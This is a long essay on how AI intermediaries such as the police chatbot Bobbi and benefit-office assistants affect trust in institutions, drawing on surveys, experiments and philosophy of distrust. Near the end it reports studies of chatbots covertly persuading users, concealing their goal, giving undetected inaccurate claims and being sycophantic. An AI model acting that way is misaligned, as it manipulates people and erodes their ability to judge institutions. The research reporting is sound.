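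The forces and Salesforce have published several figures on how much people use Bobbi. Salesforce's announcement, *UK Police Forces Transform Citizen Support with 'Bobbi', an AI Agent* (2025), covers the first week, when Humberside Police was also using it. Reading Today's *Police reveal how AI chatbot is changing the way the public reports* (2026) gives the forces' figures for the first six months. Salesforce's *Agentic case handling speeds nonemergency response for Thames Valley Police* and Isle of Wight Radio's *Police AI Assistant Shortlisted For National Innovation Award* (2026) give further accounts.

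| Account | Use | Share resolved without staff |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, December 2025 | More than 600 people in the first week | 82% |
| Reading Today, July 2026 | About 200 conversations a day | About 45% |
| Salesforce, undated | More than 200 conversations a day | 75% |
| Isle of Wight Radio, October 2026 | More than 10,000 since launch | Over 75% |

These figures are hard to reconcile. At 200 a day, Bobbi would have had about 36,000 conversations in six months and more than 60,000 by October, so "more than 10,000" is true but oddly low. Perhaps it covers only some of the chats. The share resolved can be both 45% and 75% only if the accounts define it differently or cover different periods. The 45% figure seems safer because it comes from the forces and covers six months.

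Even 45% may overstate how many people Bobbi helped, because the queries of people who give up may count as resolved, as on the American benefits phone line. Users rated Bobbi 4.6 out of 5, but people who leave a rating may be more satisfied than those who don't.

Bobbi also handles a small part of the forces' work. Their non-emergency phone line, 101, received more than 800,000 calls a year, or about 2,200 a day. Many callers wanted an update on an existing case, and some waited more than 24 minutes for a call handler who couldn't see the details. The forces now also have an online portal where people can ask for an update and receive the officer's reply. If officers do reply, this could make the police seem less indifferent to victims.

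### People who would not have called

Salesforce's *"Bobbi" Six Months On* claims that Bobbi reaches people who would never have called 101, but the evidence is a few stories. If true, the claim is important, because a victim who fears the police may get no help.

In one case, a woman whose son was having problems at school asked Bobbi whether what was happening was a crime. She later sent a thank-you note explaining that she hadn't wanted to bother the police. In another, a 16-year-old boy typed to Bobbi while his parents argued and his father made threats, because he was afraid of being overheard on the phone. An operator sent officers. Salesforce also describes a woman in Nigeria who reported threats from a former partner in Hampshire.

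The boy evidently wanted the police to come, and the mother worried about wasting their time. Neither story suggests distrust of the police. Bobbi may have made a great difference to the boy, but a live chat with a human operator would also have let him make contact silently.

Reading Today, citing the forces' own figures, reports that Bobbi has identified at least one high-risk incident every day and flags two cases of violence against women and girls on an average day. People are clearly willing to tell it about serious matters, but some might otherwise have phoned or filled in an online form, and the figures don't show how many. They also include only the cases Bobbi identified, not those it missed because someone described abuse without naming it.

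The forces could find out more by asking users what they would have done without Bobbi, and whether they had avoided the police before. Researchers could also compare reports of domestic abuse made to forces that adopted Bobbi at different times, much as Habicht and colleagues compared therapy services. Extra advertising could explain part of any rise in reports, as with the therapy services.

Automation might help people who feel at odds with an agency. Miller, Song and Keiser (2023), in *The effect of human versus automated interaction on willingness to participate*, found that people whose political views clashed with a government programme were more willing to take part if the application was automated. But they tested disagreement with a policy, and people can disagree with a programme without fearing its staff.

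People who fear the police often fear consequences, and Bobbi does little to remove those. According to Salesforce, it asks for a name, email address and phone number at the start of a chat. It also gives the operator the person's IP address, which can help to identify an internet connection. But in the experiment with Ellie, Gratch and colleagues promised participants anonymity.

Essex Police, which also uses Bobbi, keeps chats for 12 months if Bobbi only gave advice and for seven years if a human operator took over, according to its privacy notice (Essex Police, 2026). It may share information for policing or safeguarding where necessary and proportionate. The force also tells people in the notice that they will be dealing with an AI and that Bobbi makes no policing decisions. Other forces may have different rules.

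A woman whose partner hits her, and who has been selling drugs for him, may find it easier to type about the violence than to describe it to an officer. But what she types could still expose her to investigation. She may also want advice without any police involvement. Because Bobbi sends its warning in the background, a supervisor may learn about the abuse before she has agreed to speak to anyone. That could save her life if she is in immediate danger. If she is not, and she thought she was only asking a chatbot a question, she may be less willing to seek help again.

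NICE has warned that people experiencing domestic violence may avoid mental health chatbots because they worry about confidentiality. This seems at least as relevant to a chatbot run by the police. A victims' charity could offer similar advice without a direct line to a police control room, but it would also have to decide what to do when someone's life seemed to be at risk.

### AI on the phone line

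The forces offer Bobbi as an extra way to get in touch, so people who dislike it can still phone. AI now answers some calls to police as well. Police in La Mesa, California, put an AI voice assistant on their non-emergency line in 2026 (KGTV, *La Mesa Police launch AI assistant for non-emergency calls*, 2026). Police in Colorado Springs launched an AI agent for such calls in September (Smith, *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls*, 2026).

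In Britain, the Home Office is backing a system that assesses 101 calls and redirects those meant for other services, such as local councils, without connecting the caller to a call handler. Baldock (2026) reports in *New AI system set to triage non-emergency police calls* that about 4 million of the 20 million calls a year are meant for other services. The government expects the system to save the police up to £8.5 million a year, and people reporting a crime should spend less time waiting.

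During the pilot, the system screened out callers who had lost an umbrella or wanted the police to give them a lift. Most requests for a lift are probably a waste of time, but one caller may be stranded at night with someone they are afraid of and unable to say so aloud. A call handler might hear the fear in the caller's voice or be too busy to notice it. To judge the system fairly, the Home Office would need to know how many such calls the system misses and how many call handlers miss.

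## Whether an AI system changes trust in the institution behind it

A woman who distrusts the police may refuse to type anything into the police chatbot Bobbi because it belongs to them. Another may use it, get a quick and sensible answer, and think slightly better of the force. Both are cases of trust transfer, the first from the police to the chatbot and the second from the chatbot to the police, but evidence for one does not show that the other happens.

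### What transfer and substitution predict

If trust carries over from an institution to its AI, someone who expects a benefit office to cheat them will expect the same of its software.

If trust carries over from the AI to the institution, people judge the institution by how its system treats them, or by its decision to install one. The institution can then win over somewho distrusts it, but only if that person uses the system and gives the institution credit for it. For example, a claimant who thinks the institution wants to save money might dismiss a correct payment as luck but blame a wrong one on policy.

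Substitution predicts that people who distrust an official will prefer the machine, and that their opinion of the office will stay the same.

Transfer and substitution can both be true of the same person, even though distrust of the institution counts against the machine in transfer and in its favour in substitution. Suppose a claimant who trusts the office rates its caseworkers eight out of ten and its algorithm six, while a claimant who distrusts it rates the caseworkers two and the algorithm four. The distrustful claimant rates the algorithm two points lower than the trusting claimant does, which is transfer. But the caseworkers' rating is six points lower, so the distrustful claimant prefers the algorithm, which is substitution. Lee and Rich's averages for doctors and AI showed a milder version of this pattern, although the doctor scored higher than the AI in both groups.

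Researchers could therefore miss the transfer if they ask only which one people prefer, and could miss the substitution if they ask only about the algorithm.

### The same question about four institutions

Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, tested whether mentioning AI changes how much people trust an institution. Between July 2020 and April 2021, they asked Americans how much they trusted the people in charge of various institutions to do what is best for society. For example, some people rated the leaders of hospitals, and others rated the leaders of hospitals "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". Each average below is on a scale from 1 to 7 and comes from a separate sample of 730 to 873 people.

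| Institution | AI not mentioned | AI mentioned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.80 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.36 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.42 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.19 |

All four changes are statistically significant. Trust in the police fell the most, from above the midpoint of the scale to below it. Collins and Jones call the small gain for government agencies puzzling and suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI.

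Across only four institutions, there isn't much of a link between how much people trusted an institution at the start and how AI changed that trust. The police started highest and lost the most, and government agencies started lowest and gained. But companies started well below hospitals and lost about as much. A straight line through the figures for the police and government agencies would predict a loss of about 0.3 points for companies and 0.7 for hospitals. Hospitals lost only about half the predicted amount.

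The figures compare institutions, so even a perfect pattern would not show how people who distrust an institution respond to its use of AI. Each person answered only one question, so we can't see whether those who distrusted hospitals reacted differently to the mention of AI from those who trusted them. To find out, a researcher would have to measure each person's trust before mentioning AI.

The question may also have changed which institutions people were thinking about. Someone asked about "police precincts that use AI" might picture the kind of force that buys surveillance software rather than their own local force adopting a chatbot. Collins and Jones did not define AI, and facial recognition was in the news in 2020 because of lawsuits against Clearview AI.

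Training workers about implicit bias also lowered trust in companies. Companies that did so averaged 3.29, slightly below those that used AI. Perhaps people took the training as a sign that a company had a problem with bias, or disliked it for its own sake. AI damaged trust in the police more than any of the other tools did, including smartphone apps (4.32) and bias training (4.02).

These figures predate ChatGPT, and attitudes have changed since. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) cites surveys by the consultancy PwC in which the share of Danes with a positive view of AI rose from 37% in 2024 to 46% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 40% were comfortable with AI recommendations in job applications and customer service, but only 15% were comfortable with them in law and public case handling, which is closer to what a benefit office does.

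### When distrust of the institution reaches its AI

People's trust in an institution matters a great deal to whether they trust its use of AI. In Nong and Platt's survey, patients who trusted their health system were much more likely to trust it with AI. Surveys like this can't rule out that some people are just more trusting of everything, but Schiff and colleagues varied the agency at random and still found more trust in a local sheriff's use of AI than in the FBI's.

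The link is much weaker for AI in general. Lucau and colleagues compared Denmark and Romania, where levels of trust in institutions are very different. In spring 2026, 67% of Danes tended to trust their parliament, compared with 25% of Romanians. For the legal system, the figures were 90% and 45%. Yet in a survey from late 2024 and early 2025, trust in AI averaged 3.8 out of 7 in Denmark and 4.1 in Romania.

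The same survey found another large gap in confidence in the government to develop and use AI in the public interest, at roughly 71% in Denmark and 43% in Romania. So Romanians seem to have nothing against AI itself, but many don't trust their government with it. Two countries are weak evidence for a general rule, and the Romanian sample had more graduates than the Danish one (56% against 45%), which may have raised the level of trust in AI there. Still, the contrast suggests that surveys about "AI" are a poor guide to how people will react to an AI intermediary, because an intermediary always belongs to a particular person or organization.

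A much larger survey gives some support to both transfer and substitution. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed answers from 33,803 people in 24 countries on whether AI was good or bad for humanity. They sorted people into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The group with the most favourable view of AI (62.2%) was secular, held liberal views on private life and had relatively little confidence in institutions, the media and experts, which looks like substitution. But within this group, people who thought better of institutions were more likely to think well of AI, which looks like transfer.

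Flanders and Nungsari acknowledge that they can't identify either mechanism, because the survey had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace anyone. The groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in opinions of AI. Optimism about science and technology in general was by far the best predictor.

People who distrust their own government might favour a foreign AI as an alternative. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 Chinese people who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. They asked how competent and reliable respondents found the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the American chatbot ChatGPT, and how far they trusted each one emotionally, for instance to understand their needs. They also asked how much respondents trusted the government, mainly in its handling of AI. The table compares the chatbot ratings,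 on a scale from 1 to 5, of people whose trust in the government was well below or well above average (by one standard deviation).

| Trust in the chatbot | Low trust in government | High trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, competence | 3.36 | 3.81 |
| ChatGPT, competence | 3.38 | 3.62 |
| DeepSeek, emotional trust | 3.20 | 3.68 |
| ChatGPT, emotional trust | 3.11 | 3.25 |

People with low trust in the government rated ChatGPT and DeepSeek about equally, while people with high trust preferred DeepSeek.

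People who trusted the Chinese government also rated ChatGPT higher, which is hard to explain as transfer because the government neither runs ChatGPT nor encourages people to use it. Some people probably just give more trusting answers to every question. DeepSeek's ratings rose much more with trust in the government than ChatGPT's did, particularly for emotional trust (0.48 points against 0.14), which is better evidence for transfer.

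The sample was young and included many students. It left out people wary of foreign AI products, because everyone in it had used one despite China's restrictions. DeepSeek is also made by a company, and people choose whether to use it. The link to trust in the government might be stronger for a chatbot that a Chinese benefit office required people to use.

An Estonian experiment found almost no link between trust in government and willingness to use a government chatbot. In *When citizens meet the chatbot* (Alishani and Homburg, 2025), 1,058 people read about someone using a government "virtual assistant" to find out how to renew a passport, and then about someone using one to find medical help and book an appointment. Each time, they rated their willingness to use such an assistant on a seven-point scale.

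An extra point of trust in government was associated with only about 0.03 points more willingness to use the passport assistant and 0.04 points more for the medical one, and neither result was statistically significant. Expected usefulness mattered most for the passport assistant, and trust in the technology mattered most for the medical one.

This fits Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. Estonians in the sample did not trust their government much (3.23 out of 7 on average), but a person who needs a passport has to deal with it anyway, and a chatbot may be the quickest way.

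However, Alishani and Homburg's analysis may hide part of the effect, because it compared people who found the chatbot equally useful and trusted technology equally. If distrust of the government makes people doubt that its chatbot is useful, that comparison removes that part of the effect. Estonians are also more used than most people to dealing with the state online, and neither task involved an official who might want to find them at fault.

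### When the AI changes how people see the institution

A British experiment tested whether reading about government AI changes trust in the government. For *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had 1,198 people each read three short texts, one each on tax, welfare and bail. Some texts described officials doing the work as they do now, and others described AI doing it and emphasised the benefits.

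Trust in the government averaged 3.21 out of 7 after people read about officials and 3.71 after they read about the benefits of AI. Collins and Jones found a smaller increase for American agencies. The comparison favoured AI, though, because the text about AI praised it while the text about officials just described their work. Reading about officials who had become faster and more accurate might have raised trust too. One of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so a text about efficiency was likely to raise the score.

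Even the favourable text made people feel less in control. They agreed more that the country was losing control over important government decisions and that anonymous forces were making decisions about their lives, with agreement rising from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. People can therefore trust a government more and feel more powerless at the same time, so a rise in trust does not prove that a system is working well.

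Other participants read the same account of the benefits plus a paragraph about one of three risks. The government might become dependent on AI, people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or nobody might be able to see how it reached them. Each warning reduced trust to below its level in the text about officials, and the feeling of lost control rose to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI. (Dong and colleagues' British participants likewise expected the AI programs they least wanted to do the most damage to their trust in government.)

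Wuttke and colleagues think this could lead to "failure by success". A government introduces AI, the service improves and trust goes up, so the government introduces more. The public then notices the risks, and trust falls. But participants in the experiment read about benefits and risks within a few minutes, so it doesn't show that opinion will follow this course over years. Someone whose claims have gone smoothly for three years may dismiss the same warning.

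Claimants who already distrust the office probably don't need the warning. Many will assume from the start that they can't challenge the system, so they may skip the period of rising trust. The published averages combine people who trusted the government beforehand with those who didn't, so they can't confirm this.

News of a failure elsewhere could also make people suspicious of an office whose own AI has done nothing wrong. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) had people read about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had decided this, and others that a person had. Everyone then rated how likely another state's algorithm or employee was to make wrong calculations too.

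| What people read about | Another algorithm will err | Another person will err |
|---|---|---|
| Home care in Arkansas | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments in the UK | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Unemployment fraud in Michigan (technology workers) | 5.30 | 4.78 |

(Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means that an error is likely.)

The gap was about half a point each time, even among people with a background in technology. Longoni and colleagues attribute it to people seeing algorithms as alike. If a caseworker makes a terrible mistake, people can blame that caseworker, but they tend to assume that one state's algorithm is much like another's. In a further study, people rated algorithms as more alike than human officials (5.60 against 4.46), and this statistically accounted for most of the gap. When the researchers told people that the algorithms had little in common, the gap disappeared.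 It would have remained if people had simply thought that algorithms make more mistakes.

These ratings measure expected errors rather than trust in an institution, but Longoni and colleagues also argue that such failures can discourage people from applying for public services and reduce trust in government. That would be serious for benefit offices, because an Australian who remembers Robodebt could distrust a new system that doesn't use income averaging, and an agency with a good system would then lose trust because of another agency's bad one.

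The gap between algorithms and people may be smaller for those who distrust an institution. The theory behind the experiment is that we see members of our own group as individuals and outsiders as alike. Participants felt they belonged to the same group as the human officials. Someone who has had years of trouble with a benefit office may see its caseworkers as outsiders, and conclude from one caseworker's mistake that the others are the same.

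Reading about a system is also very different from depending on one. No study seems to have measured people's trust in an institution before and well after they used its AI, and compared them with people served by staff. Habicht and colleagues' study of therapy referrals did not measure trust, and Palukka and colleagues' interviews mostly concerned services without AI. So there is reasonable evidence that distrust of an institution affects how people see its AI, but the evidence that its AI affects how they see the institution is only short-term and comes from people reading descriptions.

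### Healthcare, welfare and policing compared

The balance between transfer and substitution probably depends on what a person stands to lose, who would otherwise deal with them, and what the AI does.

| | Healthcare | Welfare | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person risks | A missed illness, embarrassment, a note on their record | Lost income, a false debt, an accusation of fraud | A fine, a search, arrest or violence |
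| The human alternative | A doctor, whom many trust more than the system | A caseworker who can help or stop a payment | An officer who can use force |
| AI that helps | Therapy referral chatbot | Chatbot that explains how to apply | Bobbi |
| AI that decides or flags | Eye test that makes the diagnosis | Fraud-risk score | Software that predicts where crime will happen |
| AI that enforces | Rare | Automatic debt notices | Traffic cameras |

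Three studies asked Black Americans to choose between a person and a machine. In Bigman and colleagues' study, participants who weren't reminded of racial inequality leaned towards a doctor over a machine. In Gaozhao and colleagues' study, participants had no clear preference between an algorithm and a welfare reviewer of another race. In Miller and Keiser's study, participants leaned towards a camera over police officers when the officers were white. Black Americans seem more inclined to choose a machine when the person is more dangerous.

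But the tasks also became simpler. Deciding which patient most needs a bed takes judgment, checking a welfare form takes less, and recording that a car has crossed a line takes hardly any. People may have preferred the camera because it is good at this job, regardless of any fear of the officer. A researcher could test this by adding an option in which an officer watches the footage from an office and sends the fines by mail. If people who fear the police like this option as much as the automatic camera, they want to avoid the encounter and don't much care whether a machine replaces the officer's judgment.

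The effect of an AI system also depends on whom it replaces. Replacing a doctor with an AI is a loss for patients who trust their doctor more than the health system, but it may help patients who distrust their own doctor. The effect is harder to predict in welfare, because the same caseworker can be both a threat and a source of help. A claimant who fears being accused of fraud might want to avoid the caseworker, but still need their help when a form goes missing.

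The harm from a bad experience also depends on what the AI does, since a person can stop using an unhelpful chatbot but can't simply ignore a debt notice. It makes sense that the more encouraging results, such as the rise in therapy referrals, come mostly from AI that helps people reach a service, and that the worst damage to trust in government came from Robodebt, which both decided that people owed money and enforced the debts.

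These differences may explain an apparent contradiction in policing. In Collins and Jones's survey, mentioning AI lowered trust in the police more than in any other institution, yet traffic cameras are among the machines that people who fear the police seem most willing to accept. The cameras do work that an officer would otherwise do, whereas survey respondents may have pictured tools that officers use. A city could win support for its cameras because they keep officers away from drivers, but lose it once the police use the footage to track those drivers.

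## When distrust of an institution is justified

An AI system that makes claimants trust a benefit office more does not help them if the office keeps refusing valid claims. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that we should aim for more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy, rather than more trust in general. People therefore need evidence that helps them judge whether an office is honest, competent and reliable at the job in question. On this view, a claimant who distrusts a careless office has judged it well, and the office needs to change.

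D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust* (2020) quotes the philosopher Trudy Govier's list of grounds for distrust, which includes carelessness, lying, breaking promises, manipulating people and having no concern for them. As Robodebt showed, claimants can have good reason to distrust an office even if nobody there wishes them harm.

Justified distrust can also be out of date. Suppose an office wrongly stopped a claimant's payments twice, then replaced its managers and corrected its procedures. If the claimant hasn't heard about these changes, they have good reason to expect a third mistake, even though the office would now treat them properly. The office is responsible for showing them what has changed.

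### Distrust as protection

In *(White) Tyranny and The Democratic Value of Distrust*, Krishnamurthy (2015) argues that distrust can protect people whom the majority ignores. The main example is the 1963 campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. Store owners had promised Martin Luther King Jr. and other campaigners to take down their segregation signs, so the campaigners called off their demonstrations. A few signs came down and then went up again. King became confident that even sympathetic white people would not act without pressure, and this led to sit-ins, marches and a boycott. At one point, 2,500 demonstrators were in jail. The following year, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act.

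Krishnamurthy compares this distrust to the checks and balances in the US constitution, which James Madison defended by arguing that we cannot rely on people in power to restrain themselves. Krishnamurthy argues that if King had kept trusting white moderates, change would have come much later, if at all.

Birmingham had just elected a new mayor, Albert Boutwell, whom King considered much gentler than the police commissioner, Bull Connor. But both men were segregationists, and King did not expect Boutwell to act justly unless someone made him.

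The campaigners could also make it expensive to ignore them. King wrote that, a few days before Easter, fewer than twenty Black shoppers went into the downtown stores. A benefit office loses no income when claimants stay away, and may even save money. So claimants who distrust the office do nothing to restrain it by quietly giving up, though they might restrain it by appealing, complaining or joining a campaign.

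Krishnamurthy accepts that distrust does not always do good and can encourage extremism or violence when people are also frustrated and cynical. *Political Trust in the New Age of Autocratization* (2026) argues that distrust has many legitimate places in a democracy, but that citizens still need to assume that their fellow citizens are committed to democracy. People can assume this and still distrust a police force.

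### Distrusting people wrongly

D'Cruz (2017), in *Reasons to Renounce Distrust*, is more concerned about people who have done nothing to deserve distrust. When a passenger was unconscious on a flight from Detroit, Dr Cross, a Black physician sitting two rows away, offered to help. A flight attendant told her to put her hand down because they were looking for "actual physicians". This insulted Dr Cross and delayed the passenger's care.

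Wrongful distrust can also cause the behaviour that the distrustful person expects. D'Cruz draws on the philosopher Laurence Thomas, who wrote of looking over his shoulder for whatever had alarmed a white passer-by, then realising that it was him. Thomas argued that people find it hard to live morally when nobody treats them as decent. Similarly, a benefit claimant who expects a refusal might give short answers. If the caseworker finds them evasive and refuses the claim, both have more reason to distrust each other.

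In both examples, the people who suffer have less power than those who distrust them. A benefit office with an undeserved bad reputation is harmed less than Dr Cross was, although its caseworkers may well feel insulted. The argument therefore counts more heavily against an office that treats claimants as likely fraudsters than against claimants who are wary of the office.

D'Cruz suggests that people can give up distrust by entrusting others with something valuable, even while they still feel afraid. This gives the other party a chance to prove trustworthy. But doing so is far safer for a benefits office than for a claimant. An office that takes a claimant's word about last month's earnings risks a small overpayment, while a claimant who volunteers that a partner sometimes stays the night may be risking the money they need for rent.

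### Distrusting a system that has passed its audit

Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, argue that marginalised people can have legitimate reasons to distrust an AI system even when auditors call it trustworthy. Their argument has three main premises:

1. Trusting makes people vulnerable, so whether it makes sense depends on what they stand to gain and lose.
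2. Marginalised people often stand to lose more. They have less money and security to fall back on if a system fails them, and institutions more often use AI to investigate or punish them.
3. Auditors check a system against principles that experts have chosen, such as similar error rates for different groups. They can do this without asking whether the system's purpose harms the people it is used on.

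A system can therefore pass its audit and still be bad for some of the people it affects. Knowles and colleagues describe SyRI, a Dutch system that searched many government databases for possible benefit fraud and targeted deprived neighbourhoods. Suppose a similar system wrongly flags 5% of the honest households it checks, whatever their ethnicity. An auditor who compared error rates across ethnic groups would find no bias. But if the city used the system only in poor districts, one in twenty honest households there would face an investigation, and none in rich districts would. A resident of a poor district could accept the audit's figures and still have good reason to object to the system.

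Knowles and colleagues add that experiencing an institution's callousness is enough to make people wary of an AI it will use, even if no AI has harmed them. They also warn of "trust washing", in which an organisation points to its compliance with guidelines that have little to do with people's reasons for distrust.

The argument is stronger for some systems than for others. Someone with good reason to distrust a fraud score may have much less reason to distrust a chatbot that explains a form, even if the same office runs both. Knowles and colleagues call their account speculative and do not say how common such distrust is. The University of Michigan's survey found that not all marginalised groups share it.

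### What distrust can cost

A more serious objection is that distrust can keep people from care, money or protection they need. A patient with diabetes who avoids a clinic could lose their sight. A family that expects a benefit office to trick them may never claim money they are owed, and a woman who fears the police may stay with a violent partner. Even if their distrust is justified, it harms them rather than the institution. *Skepticism the virtue of preemptive distrust* points out that philosophers have paid little attention to how distrust can be both necessary and harmful to the person who feels it.

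Part of the answer is that people can use a service without trusting it. The patient can expect rudeness and still have the eye test, because going blind would be worse. The family can claim, keep copies of every letter and appeal if the office refuses. Matthes (2015) replied to Krishnamurthy in *On the Democratic Value of Distrust* that distrust is sometimes a choice not to rely on someone, not just a belief about them. If so, people can keep the belief but choose to rely on the institution when too much is at stake.

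But keeping copies and preparing appeals takes time, and frightened people may not weigh up the risks so calmly. The objection therefore shows that justified distrust is bad to live with, but not that people should believe an untrustworthy office is trustworthy. Knowles and colleagues say those who build and use AI should make sure that the most disadvantaged people gain more from trusting it than they risk.

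### A courteous AI in an unchanged office

If a benefit office installs a charming assistant but still decides claims exactly as before, claimants might trust the office more and check its decisions less. In Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, a short, favourable text about government AI raised trust, and an assistant can talk to claimants for much longer and answer their doubts one by one.

Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how far AI can change people's minds, though neither measured trust in institutions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and humans try to persuade people online about ten British policy issues. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more. The AI's advantage seems to have come from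 how much information it could give. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

People could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If the same is true of claimants, they would struggle to notice when an assistant wrongly told them that the office rarely makes mistakes. But the AI's effect mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months after the conversations.

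Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved support by about 1 percentage point, whereas a single, openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

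The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered it. A benefit office's assistant would not have this problem, because claimants would contact it about the office's own work, but most would want to know when their payment will arrive rather than spend a quarter of an hour debating whether the office is fair. Those who distrust the office might also discount anything its assistant said in its favour. The two studies give reason to worry about an assistant that argues for the office, but they offer little evidence about one that is merely courteous.

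### Two offices with the same assistant

Imagine two benefit offices, North and South. Each receives 1,000 valid claims a year and wrongly refuses 100. Both install the same friendly assistant. North also trains its staff and corrects its rules, which cuts wrongful refusals to 40. South changes nothing else. A year later, average trust has risen by the same amount at both offices.

Suppose also that every wrongly refused claimant who appeals wins, but that people who trust an office are less likely to appeal. The figures below are invented to show what could happen.

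| | Both offices, before | North, after | South, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Valid claims refused | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Share of those refused who appeal | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Eligible claimants left without the money | 40 | 24 | 60 |

In South, the office is no more accurate than before, but 20 more eligible people go without money because they believed wrong decisions were right. Their distrust used to protect them, and the assistant weakened it without giving them any reason to think the office's decisions had improved.

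South's claimants are partly right. The assistant treats them with more respect, which is part of procedural justice, and they can reasonably trust the office to answer their questions politely. But they are mistaken to trust it more with their claims. A survey that asked only about "trust in the benefit office" would not distinguish between these two kinds of trust.

North's claimants are better off, but they may not be judging the office any more accurately. Their trust rose by the same amount as in South, where decisions had not improved, so the assistant could account for the whole rise. If North returned to 100 wrongful refusals the following year, its claimants might keep trusting it.

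### Trust that tracks conduct

In both places, people's trust in the office is not linked to how it behaves. Trust in an institution should count as rebuilt only if it rises when the institution's conduct improves and falls when that conduct worsens. To test this, researchers need to measure conduct, such as the number of valid claims an office refuses, and survey trust in the same part of its work. They also need to look at several offices or several years, since a single rise in trust could have many causes.

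Some large changes in trust fail this test, such as the jump in Republicans' confidence in the police when the presidency changed hands. Similarly, Velez and colleagues found that people whom their chatbot covertly tried to persuade against their views trusted the platform about as much as those who had an ordinary chatbot. They did notice something, since they rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. But many had seen little or no persuasion, so they had little to react to.

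*Race & Political Trust* is more hopeful. To explain why minority groups in the United States do not always trust the government less than white people do, it proposes that trust depends on how just the government seems to people. If so, fairer treatment could raise trust, provided people can see it. But an office could also raise trust by falsely convincing people that it had become fairer, so the test has to compare trust with the office's actual conduct.

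Distrust can remain justified for some time after an institution's conduct improves. A claimant who lost three months' rent because an office wrongly refused their claim has good reason to stay wary after one correct payment, because misplaced trust could harm them far more than a few extra months of caution. Claimants who remain wary for a year after the office improves may be judging it sensibly on the evidence they have. It would be more worrying if they relaxed as soon as a chatbot was introduced, or if they were still just as wary after several years of accurate decisions that they could see for themselves.

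## Designing AI that represents an institution to people who distrust it

An office that often refuses valid claims should fix its decisions before it buys an assistant, because nothing the assistant says will make up for wrongful refusals. An office that treats people properly still has to decide what its AI may do, who reads the conversations and who can overrule the AI. Each of these choices removes only some of the reasons for distrust.

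### What the AI may do

An AI that only informs or helps people poses the least risk to those who fear harm from an institution, but someone who misses a deadline because of its bad advice may still lose a month's benefit.

An office can also give the AI to its caseworkers, so that claimants still talk to a person. This suits claimants who distrust the office because its staff are slow or get the rules wrong. Chen, Esposito and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers (*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*). Seeing the chatbot's answers to hypothetical client questions improved the caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40% on average, and by more on difficult questions.

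Caseworkers used the chatbot less in their real jobs. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles County, about 65% of those with access tried it. They typed an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time. The developer, Nava, led the evaluation, which reported outcomes for caseworkers but not whether their clients came to trust the agencies more. Code for America is working with the AI company Anthropic on a similar tool that gives caseworkers the rules for SNAP, the main US food benefit.

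A caseworker who relies too heavily on AI can carry its mistakes into decisions supposedly made by a person. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes through a family's case notes but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complicated cases. Newer models may do better, but a caseworker would have to keep reading the notes to know.

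The AI's job can also grow over time. An office might install an assistant to explain forms and later start using its transcripts to look for fraud. Claimants who had spoken freely would then have good reason to feel betrayed. The office can guard against this by publishing a list of things the AI will never do, so that claimants can hold the office to that commitment.

### Telling people what it is and whom it serves

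Some people suspect that a friendly chatbot has a hidden purpose, and telling them that it is an AI does little to address that suspicion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

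| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of people in every group said afterwards that they had been, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) likewise found that a basic AI label had no significant effect on how people saw a chatbot that was too eager to agree with them. More specific warnings slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot but had limited effect on whether its advice swayed them.

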